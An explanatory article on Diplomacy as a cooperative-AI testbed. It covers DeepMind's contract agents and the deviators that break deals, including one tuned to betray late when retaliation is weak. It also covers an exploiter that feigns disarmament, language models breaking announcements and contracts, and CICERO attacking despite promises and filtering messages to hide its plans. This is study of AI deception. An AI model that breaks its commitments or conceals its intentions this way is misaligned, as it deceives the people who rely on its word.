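# CICERO and DeepMind's negotiating agents: the game of Diplomacy as a test of cooperative AI

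## The game of Diplomacy and why researchers on cooperation chose it

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959. Each player commands one of the European powers of 1901 and tries to control most of the map. No player starts out strong enough to do this alone, so players talk in private and agree to help one another. They then decide whether to keep these agreements, which the rules don't enforce. Meta describes the game as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*.

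In late 2022, two research groups published artificial intelligence (AI) systems that negotiate in Diplomacy. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built agents that exchange formal contracts with one another, while Meta built CICERO, which writes to human players in English. Both grew out of several years' work on a version of the game without talking. During those years, some researchers argued that their field had concentrated too heavily on games in which cooperation is impossible.

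### How the game works

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The board has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). A player begins with three or four centres and the same number of units, which are armies or fleets. Each centre supports one unit, so players may build units when they gain centres and may have to disband units when they lose them. The first to hold 18 centres, a majority, wins. Players can also agree to a draw.

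A year has two turns of movement, in spring and autumn, and a winter adjustment when centres change hands. Before each movement turn the players negotiate. Then they secretly write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. The game uses no dice. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Only one unit fits in a province and all units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. Support breaks this tie by letting a unit that could itself reach the disputed province add its strength to another unit there, including one that belongs to a different player.

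*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the CICERO paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, includes a sample exchange that shows the kind of bargain that follows. Austria wants to move from Vienna into Bohemia and asks for the support of Italy's army in Tyrolia. In return, Italy asks for help moving into Bulgaria, and Austria answers that its army in Serbia has orders to support Italy's attack from Greece. Suppose that a Turkish army stands in Bulgaria. If Austria keeps its word, the attack is two units against one, the Turkish army has to leave, and Italy's army moves in, which puts Italy in position to gain another supply centre. If Austria orders Serbia to hold instead, the attack is one against one and the Italian army stays in Greece. Austria still gets Italy's support into Bohemia, because Italy had to commit its orders before it could see Austria's.

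The rules don't penalize Austria for breaking its promise of support. Italy can respond only in later turns, by refusing to help Austria or by allying with Turkey. Support can also fail through no fault of Austria's, for example if a Turkish unit in Rumania cuts it by attacking Serbia. Because all orders become public, Italy can distinguish this from a broken promise, but it can't tell whether Austria was lying when it promised or changed its mind later.

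Game theorists call this sort of communication cheap talk, meaning that players give up nothing by talking and aren't bound by what they say. Players call the game with negotiation press Diplomacy and the game without it no-press Diplomacy. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out that the two games are otherwise identical, with the same legal orders producing the same results. Talk can therefore matter only by changing what players choose to do.

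Private talk does seem to matter a good deal. Paquette and colleagues found that, in human games, support for another power's units made up almost the same share of all support orders with private talk (14.4%) as without it (14.7%). But 23.6% of those supports were decisive with private talk, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them, compared with 7.7% when players could not talk. Part of the gap probably has another cause, since players who cannot talk use support orders as signals, for instance to propose an alliance, and a signal need not be militarily useful. Still, a threefold difference suggests that promises have value even when they are unenforceable.

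### Why Cooperative AI wanted such a game

Cooperative AI is the research programme on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out its scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They place games on a scale from those where the players' interests coincide completely to those where they conflict completely. Most situations are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

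Chess and Go are games of pure conflict. They are two-player and zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses, and neither has any reason to believe what the other says. Such games are also mathematically convenient, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that this convenience is why the games have received so much attention. By their rough count, 10 to 15% of the references on multi-agent topics in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. They object that an agent cannot learn to cooperate in a setting that offers no opportunity for it.

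Once a game has a third player, any two can gain by combining against the other. Six-player poker mostly avoids this, because it forbids collusion and most players fold early, usually leaving two people in a hand. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind make this point about poker in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), and argue that in Diplomacy, by contrast, two-player situations are rare and alliances are essential. Diplomacy is also far larger than chess. A chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves in a turn, while the orders of all seven Diplomacy players can combine in between 10^21 and 10^64 ways.

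*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions Diplomacy only in passing, but the game clearly fits its agenda. According to the paper, cooperation depends on understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and having institutions such as norms and laws. Diplomacy players need understanding and communication every turn, but the game gives them no ready-made credible commitments or institutions. Yoram Bachrach and Thore Graepel worked on both this agenda and DeepMind's Diplomacy agents. Anthony and colleagues recognized that agents that learn to establish trust might also learn to exploit it, and they proposed using the game as a sandbox to study manipulation before it appeared anywhere important.

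### Learning from people and learning from copies

Computer scientists have written Diplomacy programs since the 1980s. For a long time, these programs used hand-written rules and played poorly. The systems that replaced them use two learned components, a policy and a value function. The policy is a neural network that gives the probability of each possible move in a position. The value function estimates how well each player will do from that position. A network can learn a policy by imitation, which means predicting the moves people made in recorded games, or by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself and shifting towards whatever worked.

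DipNet, built by Paquette and colleagues, was the first Diplomacy program to learn from a large collection of human games, more than 150,000. Playing alone against six copies of Albert, until then the strongest program, DipNet won 28.9% of its games, where an equally strong player could expect to win about 14%. One Albert against six DipNets won 5.8%. The team then trained DipNet further by self-play. Its overall rating hardly changed, but it became worse at helping other powers, as the share of its supports for them that were decisive fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

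The DeepMind team got more out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of play. Their agents began with imitation. In each position, the program sampled some candidate moves for itself and some likely moves for everyone else, used the value function to estimate how each candidate would turn out, and chose the best. The networks then trained on those choices, and the process repeated. A single DipNet among six of the new agents scored 2.3% at most. A single new agent among six DipNets scored between 19% and 26%, which is above an equal share of about 14% but a much less lopsided result. Of the three training methods, the one that did best among other newly trained agents did worst among DipNets.

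Meta's researchers ran the cleaner test. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that never saw a human game. Each turn, its policy network proposed moves for every player, and the program searched among them for an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing theirs alone. The policy and value networks then learned from the result. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, its performance depended on the other players. A single agent built on human data did extremely badly against six DORAs, but a single DORA also did badly against six agents built on human data.

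This happens because a game with room for cooperation can have many equilibria, and skill in one is no use in another. Driving on the left, for example, works only where other people do the same. Copies of one program settle on their own conventions about what a move signals or whom to help, and nothing pushes those conventions towards the human ones. This does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but in Diplomacy it leaves an agent without allies. The six opponents in the DORA experiment were programs standing in for people, but the CICERO paper reports the same weakness in games with several human players.

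Meta responded by keeping self-play but tying it to how people play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent called Diplodocus. Its planning algorithm penalizes moves that depart from a policy trained to imitate people. The penalty is somewhat weaker for the agent's own moves than for those it predicts for other players, who are expected to stay close to human habits. The team tested two versions in 200 games with 62 people, with one agent and six anonymous humans in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. CICERO used this approach to planning and added conversation.

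### The objection that only one player can win

Diplomacy as a whole is zero-sum, which makes it an awkward game for studying cooperation, as Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) emphasize in *Welfare Diplomacy*. Two players can help each other, but only at the expense of the other five, and the partnership has to end if either of them is to win outright. No agreement could leave all seven better off. A skilled player can therefore be expected to put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining others. *Welfare Diplomacy* notes that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has funded work on AI for Diplomacy with deception among its stated subjects.

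Lasting cooperation does happen in Diplomacy, but a draw doesn't increase the total score that players share. About 60% of the human games in DipNet's collection ended in a draw, often because several players had combined to stop a leader. Under the rule that Meta's researchers used, each player in a draw scores the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everybody's squares, so the seven scores always add up to one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists exclusion and collusion among the harms that better cooperation might cause, and standard Diplomacy rewards both.

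The objection is right that Diplomacy cannot measure whether agents can find arrangements that are good for everyone. It applies less to a narrower use of the game, which is to test whether two players can rely on each other when either might gain by betraying the other. DeepMind and Meta mostly used it this way.

Mukobi and colleagues wanted the broader measurement, so they changed the scoring. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player receives points every winter equal to the centres they hold minus the units they keep. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. All seven players can prosper by disarming, though a player who disarms tempts the neighbours to attack.

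For a simplified board with six or more players, they proved that mutual disarmament can be stable. Each player takes one neutral centre and disarms in an agreed year, and if anyone cheats, the others seize the cheat's centres. An earlier agreed year leaves all the players better off. The agreement fails only if that year is two years before the end, because a cheat still has time to grab territory but the others no longer have time to retaliate.

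Peace of this kind depends on a credible threat of punishment, which the language models of 2023 did not provide. The team had copies of a single model play all seven powers in ten-year games. GPT-4 reached the highest joint welfare, while many of the other models did no better than random play. The researchers then built an exploiter. It behaved like the GPT-4 agent until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, switched to one of DeepMind's no-press networks to capture centres, and finally disarmed to collect its points. A single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense. The researchers called the models "extremely dovish and credulous", as they kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker well after the attacks had begun. The exact scores are rough because each condition had only five games, but the games clearly show that the models failed to punish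 the attacker.

The new rules also have a drawback, because Welfare Diplomacy has no community of skilled human players and so no large collection of human games to imitate. Diplodocus had needed such a collection to play well with people. DeepMind and Meta stayed with the original game.

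## DeepMind's agents: contracts, broken promises and punishment

Kramár and colleagues built DeepMind's negotiators from the no-press agents, which play without communicating, that Anthony and colleagues had trained. They left the agents' policy and value networks unchanged and added procedures for making deals before each turn. Because the deals are formal contracts, a program can check exactly whether an agent has kept one. This let the team write some agents that break deals and others that punish the breakers, and run thousands of games to see which won.

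An earlier DeepMind experiment shows why self-interested agents might need contracts. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips and on each turn must either give one to another player or throw one away. Whoever has the most chips from other players at the end wins, and players who tie split the prize. Two players who swap chips can therefore take half the prize each and leave the third with nothing, but whoever gives first may get nothing back. Agents that learned independently ended up throwing away all their chips, so each got a third of the prize.

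The agents began to trade once they could sign contracts that the game enforced. They also traded, though less, when the researchers replaced enforcement with a fine for breaking a contract. Both the enforcement and the fine came from outside the group of players, and Hughes and colleagues asked how contracts might survive without either. In Diplomacy, the players have to do any punishing themselves.

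### What a contract is and how two agents agree on one

A contract in DeepMind's work involves two players and covers only the next turn. It is a pair D = (R_i, R_j), where R_i and R_j are the sets of moves that players i and j may still make. A move is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. In one of the paper's examples, Red may not send its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and must send its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. To make an agent comply, the program sets the probability of every move outside the agent's set to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

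The team tried two protocols, or sets of rules for reaching a deal. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is peace. Each agent decides separately whether to offer peace to each of the other six, and a contract exists when both sides have offered it. Neither side may then move into a province occupied by the other's units, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do these things. An agent can be at peace with several others at once.

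An agent decides whether to offer a peace contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. In the simulations with the contract, the agent and its possible partner choose only moves that respect the peace, while in the others every player moves freely. The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from each resulting position, and the agent offers peace if the average estimate is higher with the contract.

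The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more specific deals, because each contract sets the orders for every unit on both sides. An agent can propose one contract to each of the others. It then chooses one contract from those it has sent or received, and a deal is made only if both partners choose the same one. Each agent can therefore have only one partner per turn and has to compete for that partner. A contract that mostly benefits its proposer will probably lose to a better offer from another agent.

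No agent could examine every possible contract, since any legal move by one player can be paired with any legal move by the other. Instead, the program samples moves for both players from the policy, keeps the most promising and considers all the pairings among them. It scores each pairing with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that multiplies together what the two sides gain compared with having no deal:

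score = (i's chance with the deal − i's chance without it) × (j's chance with the deal − j's chance without it)

In a made-up example, each side has a 0.14 chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise these chances to 0.18 and 0.17, so the gains are 0.04 and 0.03 and the score, their product, is 0.0012. Another would raise them to 0.22 and 0.15, with gains of 0.08 and 0.01 and a score of 0.0008. The first contract scores higher even though the second has the larger total gain, because multiplying the gains favors a more even split. The program gives no credit to a deal that leaves either side worse off than no deal would.

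A player's no-deal figure is harder to estimate than this suggests, because a player who turns down one partner can sign with another. If the second player in the example can get 0.16 from someone else, a contract that gives them 0.15 is no longer worth signing, and the score of the better contract drops from 0.0012 to 0.0004. The program therefore simulates several rounds of bargaining among all seven players. In each round it finds the best deal for every pair and raises the players' no-deal figures to reflect their best alternative.

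All this requires an agent to know what its partner wants. DeepMind's agents shared the same policy and value networks, so an agent estimated its partner's prospects with the same network that the partner used. Human negotiators have no such access to each other's preferences.

### What contracts were worth

Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding. They ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiators and silent agents, from one negotiator and six silent agents to six negotiators and one silent agent. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

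The silent agents had the same networks and chose their moves by the same method, so the deals must explain the difference. Exact contracts probably helped more than peace because they let two players arrange a joint attack, while peace only stops them from attacking each other. The researchers note that a different type of contract might have done better under Mutual Proposal.

### What happened when agents could break them

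The team then removed the guarantee and introduced deviators, which negotiate exactly like the other agents but don't have to comply. The Simple Deviator signs a contract and then chooses its move as if the contract did not exist, though it may still comply by accident. The Conditional Deviator compares the best move it can find with the best move that its contracts allow, assuming in both cases that its partner will comply. If the unrestricted move scores higher by any amount, it breaks the contract.

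The Simple Deviator had a clear advantage over agents that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did. Deviators benefit because, under Propose-Choose, they know exactly what their partner has agreed to do and can plan around it.

Both deviators decide whether to break a contract only after signing it, when they compare moves. They therefore break commitments without having planned to mislead, but their partners are as exposed as they would be to a deliberate liar.

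### Refusing to deal and striking back

DeepMind tested two defences. Both negotiate in good faith at first, but if a player breaks a contract with them, they treat that player differently for the rest of the game. Binary Negotiators make no further deals with that player. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call this "a mild reaction", since the player loses a partner but doesn't gain an enemy.

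Sanctioning agents go further and play to reduce the deviator's chance of winning. Instead of choosing the move with the highest value for itself, V_i, a sanctioning agent chooses the move with the highest value of

V_i − αV_j

where V_j is the deviator's chance of winning and α sets how much weight the punishment gets. If α is zero, the agent ignores the offence. If α is very large, it cares only about making the deviator lose. The team used α = 1, which weights the two aims equally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one move would leave the agent with a 0.20 chance of winning and the deviator with 0.25, while another would leave them with 0.18 and 0.15. The scores are −0.05 and 0.03, so the agent picks the second move. It gives up 0.02 of its own chance of winning to take 0.10 from the deviator.

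Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and eliminated it in some mixtures of agents, though deviators could still have an advantage when few Binary Negotiators were in the game. Sanctioning agents did better, winning much more often than the deviators when they were in the majority. Neither defence puts its users at a disadvantage in a game where everybody complies, because they then behave just like ordinary negotiators.

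The Conditional Deviator is easy to punish, however. It breaks a contract for even the smallest gain, often early in the game when a more careful deviator would wait, and then faces several hostile players for many turns.

### The deviator that learned to wait

Kramár and colleagues built such an agent, the Learned Deviator, and tuned it against six sanctioning agents. It keeps every contract until a turn when breaking one would raise its estimated chance of winning by more than a set threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate is below a second threshold. It then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

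The program measures the risk of retaliation by taking the smaller of the strongest partner's chance of winning after the breach and the combined chance of all players other than that partner and the deviator. It considers the partner's chance because a player with good prospects usually has the units to hit back. The measure is also low when the partner and the deviator are the only serious contenders, because the partner then already has good reason to attack the deviator and provoking it changes little. For example, if the deviator would have a 0.60 chance of winning, its strongest partner 0.35 and everyone else 0.05 combined, the measure is 0.05.

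The researchers tried a grid of values for the two thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, and kept the pair that won most often. The resulting agent was patient:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
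| Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The high win rate after a betrayal overstates the benefit of betrayal, because the agent breaks a contract only when it is in a favourable position and would have won many of those games anyway. The last row is a better guide to the overall benefit. If every game has a winner, an edge of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games while each sanctioning agent wins about 14.3%. Over 40,000 games, chance typically shifts a win rate of this size by nearly 0.2 percentage points, and choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result. The researchers treat the advantage as real but slight, though it may be close to zero. Either way, the threat of sanctions removed nearly all the benefit of breaking contracts. Against agents that did not respond, breaking contracts had brought two or three times as many wins.

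Kramár and colleagues note that people behave similarly, sometimes keeping their promises in Diplomacy until one decisive betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game itself may cause this by rewarding players who break an agreement when the victim can no longer respond. Welfare Diplomacy's disarmament agreements had the same weakness near the end.

### Do sanctions make agents honest?

The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that when most players punish broken contracts, a player doesn't benefit from breaking them often. This is a weaker result than the figure of 99.7% or more suggests, because that figure comes partly from the design of the Learned Deviator, which starts out keeping every contract and can change its behaviour only once per game. It learned by searching over just two numbers, and a more flexible deviator might have found better opportunities. For example,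 sanctioning agents respond only to contracts broken with them, so an agent could try betraying one weak partner while staying on good terms with the other five. And an agent that keeps its promises until its victim is too weak to retaliate is reliable only while its partners remain strong.

A more serious difficulty is that punishing others also hurts the punisher. In the example above, the sanctioning agent gave up some of its own chance of winning. Every possible victim benefits when deviators are deterred, including those who never punish anyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, describe this as a second-order dilemma, because each agent would prefer to leave the punishing to others. In their game, an agent could spend one token on punishment to take three from its target. People who played an earlier version used punishment more than reward,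 while all of the language models tested did the opposite.

DeepMind's main experiments could not show whether this would undermine cooperation, because the team had programmed the agents to punish and had frozen their networks, so no agent could learn that it would do better by letting an offence go. In a separate analysis, the researchers considered sanctioning agents that could also break contracts or stop punishing. They found that the population was only near an equilibrium, since some agents could gain a little by changing their behaviour. If a few begin to deviate, punishing them all becomes more of a burden, which gives the others more reason to stop. Bachrach and Kramár acknowledge that this could gradually erode cooperation. Simple repeated games, by contrast, can have cooperative equilibria that are fully stable.

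The setting also made enforcement easier than it would be among people. The experiments involved no humans or natural language, each contract covered one turn and two players, and every breach was unmistakable. CICERO had to deal with promises in English, which can be vague or conditional, so a player must first decide whether the other player has broken one. An agent that punishes by mistake could turn a reliable ally into an enemy for the rest of the game, and DeepMind's results don't show how often that would happen.

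### Repeated play, reputation and stronger contracts

Kramár and colleagues suggest having the same agents play many games against each other, so that a betrayal at the end of one would have consequences in the next. Agents could also keep records of one another's reliability, or rely on something like a court to remedy broken contracts. The team did not test these ideas in Diplomacy, but researchers have since tried related ones with language models in simpler games.

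The results for repeated play are mixed. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models announced their moves and then acted in each of ten rounds. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. Some broken announcements helped the whole group, as when copies of Llama 4 Maverick announced expensive orders and then ordered cheap meals, which they usually did.

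*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to DeepMind's experiment. In it, language models carried out supply contracts that nothing enforced, with payments and deliveries alternating over 11 weeks. One of the opponents was a program that complied until the model broke the contract and then stopped cooperating, much like a Binary Negotiator. The models, told only to maximize their own payoff, still broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. The threat of refusing further deals doesn't deter a breach when no deals remain, and the Learned Deviator exploited the same weakness.

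Telling the models that they would deal with the same partner again, or instructing them not to break the contract first, reduced the rate sharply. It also reduced their payoffs, so a user who cares only about profit would have a reason to leave such instructions out.

Cooperation through repeated play also depends on keeping the same partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation among language models in games where each player does better by not cooperating. Cooperation based on repetition fell drastically when the models' partners changed from round to round, even though the models could see records of their new partners' past behaviour. This result is discouraging for reputation in Diplomacy, where players often face new opponents. The most effective methods were a trusted third party that chose moves on the players' behalf and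 contracts that attached payments to particular actions. No one had to punish a breach of these contracts, because the game made the payments automatically.

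## CICERO: how it planned, talked and played against people

Unlike DeepMind's agents, CICERO negotiated in ordinary English. Bakhtin and colleagues, who published the system in *Science* in November 2022, split the work between a planning module, which chose moves, and a language model, which wrote messages about them. This let the team tie CICERO's messages to its planned moves, which helped both its honesty and its play.

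### One turn, from prediction to message

At the start of a turn, CICERO predicts what every player will do. Its first predictions come from a policy network trained to imitate people, which takes as input the board, the recent orders and CICERO's own conversations. The planning algorithm, piKL, then adjusts the network's probabilities, assuming that people play roughly as they have in the past but lean towards moves that are good for them. CICERO chooses the move with the best expected result against the adjusted predictions.

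The program makes a separate prediction for each opponent because conversations are private. If CICERO, playing Italy, has told Austria that it will move to Venice, its prediction for France must not assume that France knows.

CICERO bases each message on an intent, which pairs its chosen move with a move for the recipient. Its own move in the intent is always the one it currently plans to play. For the recipient, it considers moves that the recipient is fairly likely to make and that a person might plausibly bring up at that point in the conversation, then picks the one that would help CICERO most. The message is therefore often a proposal that the recipient has some reason to accept. The language model writes several candidate messages from the intent, filters reject the bad ones, and CICERO sends one of the rest.

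One example in the paper shows how replies change CICERO's plan. CICERO, playing France, is fighting England and has just proposed a truce. If England accepts and offers to leave the English Channel, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust CICERO, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and prepares for one. If England accepts on condition that CICERO's armies leave Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because leaving both provinces would make it too vulnerable.

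CICERO plans again after every message it sends or receives and submits its latest plan when time runs out, so a message can match the plan when sent and still turn out to be false. In the league games, for speed, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player, and only a message from that player could interrupt it. What CICERO wrote to one player could therefore lag slightly behind what it had just discussed with another.

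### Teaching a language model to follow a plan

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It learned general English from internet text, then trained on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games played on the website webDiplomacy. It learned to predict each message from the conversation so far, the state of the game and the sender's rating. During play, the team always set the rating to match the top fifth of players so that the model would imitate them.

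A model trained this way writes messages that sound like a Diplomacy player's but have no particular connection to CICERO's plans. To connect the two, the team had to label every training message with an intent. The game records contained only the messages and the orders that players eventually submitted, and those orders make poor labels. Suppose England promises to support France into Belgium and then attacks Belgium. If England's real orders were the label, the model would learn to promise support when planning an attack.

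The researchers therefore trained another network to read a conversation and predict the orders that followed, using only turns in which the players seemed to have told the truth. To find these turns, they used an early dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and left out the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The network then labelled all the messages, including the lies, with the orders their words suggested. The lies stayed in the dialogue model's training data, but England's promise would now be labelled as support.

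Players also change their minds after an honest message. To allow for this, the researchers gave the network each conversation only up to that message, followed by invented lines in which both players confirmed they had entered their orders. On 194 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, the final network got 97% right, compared with 77% for the simplest version. Leaving out the untruthful turns accounted for the last four percentage points of the improvement, or about eight messages.

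Two expert players then rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations. Both had co-written the paper, but they did not know which version had produced each message.

| Share of messages rated | Conversation only | With the game state | With the game state and intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the game state | 61.9% | 84.1% | 87.3% |
| Consistent with CICERO's plan | 76.2% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
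| High quality compared with an average human's | 20.6% | 29.4% | 37.3% |

Intents helped most with keeping messages consistent with the plan, cutting the share of inconsistent messages from about 17% to 7%. The experts chose interesting situations, so the error rate may have been different in ordinary play. They also rated the messages before any filtering.

### How piKL balances good moves and human ones

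Imitation alone would have made CICERO easy to fool. In one position, a policy that only imitated people put the chance that England would send an army to Norway at 94%. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the policy now put the chance of a move to Belgium at 85%. Bakhtin and colleagues think this happens because people rarely send such messages without a real agreement, so the network treats the thanks as evidence of one.

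Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had introduced piKL to combine strong play with human-like play. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better. The algorithm assumes that each player i wants a policy π_i that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

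Here u_i is the player's expected value when the others follow their own policies, π_−i, and τ_i is the human-like policy. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum runs over all possible moves a. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets how strongly piKL penalizes this divergence. piKL predicts that players will do what people usually do when λ is large, and whatever is best for them when it is small.

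To find the policy, the program multiplies the human-like probability of each move by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected value, and scales the results to add up to one. Suppose that a player has two moves. People choose the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, but the first is worth 0.1 and the second 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the calculation is:

first move: 0.8 × exp(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.17

second move: 0.2 × exp(0.3/0.1) ≈ 4.02

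The new probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.65, so piKL now expects the better move more often than not. With λ = 1, the same values give about 0.77 and 0.23, hardly different from the human-like policy. The result for λ = 0.1 is a compromise that scores better than either extreme:

| Policy | Expected value | KL divergence | U with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like (0.8, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
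| Always the second move | 0.30 | 1.61 | 0.14 |
| piKL (0.35, 0.65) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

After each update, the program averages the new policy with the earlier ones and recalculates the values, because a move's value depends on what the other players do. CICERO ran 256 rounds of this process for each opponent.

CICERO made these predictions with a range of λ values, from 0.001 to 0.3, which it then adjusted to the position. High values represent opponents who will probably do what their messages suggest, and low values represent opponents who will follow their own interests. CICERO gives a promise less weight the more its maker would gain by breaking it, and has no separate lie detector during play.

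CICERO's own promises carried less weight. When it chose its own move, it added to each move's expected value only 0.003 times the logarithm of the move's probability under the human-like policy. Suppose CICERO has promised a move, and the policy, given the conversation, makes that move 99 times as likely as an attack. CICERO still attacks if doing so raises its expected share of the final score by more than 1.4 percentage points. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator broke its contracts for any gain, and CICERO's threshold was not much higher. CICERO did, however, base its later messages on the new plan.

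As with Diplodocus, the value estimates came from self-play that stayed close to human play. Simulating conversations would have taken too much computation, so the copies of CICERO never talked to each other in training. The team relied instead on the human games, where the combinations of orders reflected deals players had made in private.

### The filters, and what CICERO left unsaid

The dialogue model often contradicted itself or discussed impossible moves. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, checked for errors like these and rejected 53% of the messages the model generated in the league. Simpler rules blocked insults, repetition and references to subjects the model tended to invent facts about, such as time zones and previous games.

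Another filter checked messages against CICERO's plan. It estimated how likely the planned move would seem before and after a message, and rejected the message if it made the move seem noticeably less likely. On the team's test messages, the filter caught 65% of those that contradicted the plan, but also rejected 24% of the others. Only 20 of the test messages contradicted the plan, so the 65% is rough.

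Because CICERO based its messages on its real plan, it might tell a victim about an attack. To prevent this, it sampled eight candidate messages and used piKL to predict how the recipient would respond to each. It then calculated how well its planned move would do against each response. If the best and worst candidates differed enough, which the team expected about 15% of the time, CICERO discarded the worst three and picked one of the other five at random.

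If CICERO plans to take Belgium from France, for instance, a message that mentions Belgium will probably prompt France to defend it, so that message scores badly. A message about Italy does no harm. CICERO can hide an attack this way without stating a falsehood. In the paper's sample messages, CICERO, playing England, similarly leaves out part of its plan to land an army in Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem.

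The value filter does not test whether a message is true, so a helpful falsehood would pass it, and only the check against the plan could block it. When experts preferred one message in a pair of accepted and rejected messages, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

Members of the team describe CICERO as honest but not fully open. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, the researcher Mike Lewis said that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab", though it sometimes changed its plans. Noam Brown, another researcher, says in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that it would "strategically leave out information". The same article reports that early versions lied more and did poorly.

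Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO did better when it lied less, even if this meant telling a player it was about to attack them. If so, the leaks that the value filter was built to stop may not have mattered much. The team's published comparisons do not include a version designed to lie, so the claim that honesty improved CICERO's results rests on the developers' account. Critics have also disputed how honest it was.

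### Forty games against people

From 19 August to 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped at the end of 1908 if nobody had won. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game.

CICERO's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta called this "more than double" its opponents' average, but the scores in each game add up to 100%, so a high score for CICERO lowers the average of the others. CICERO's score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. It came fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, which put it in the top 10%. Of the 19 who played at least five, only one did better, averaging 35.1% over 11 games.

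The league included both new and experienced players. One participant, who wrote on Reddit as Specialist-Regret241 and had finished ahead of CICERO in two of three games, saw a wide range of skill but none of the game's very best players. The results show that CICERO was a strong player in this league and at this speed, but they do not show that it could beat experts.

CICERO's results also leave open how much its conversation contributed, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out. The team never tested a silent version, or one without intents, against people. MetaAI_Official, the team's Reddit account, explained that such a version would probably have frustrated the other players and quickly revealed itself as an AI.

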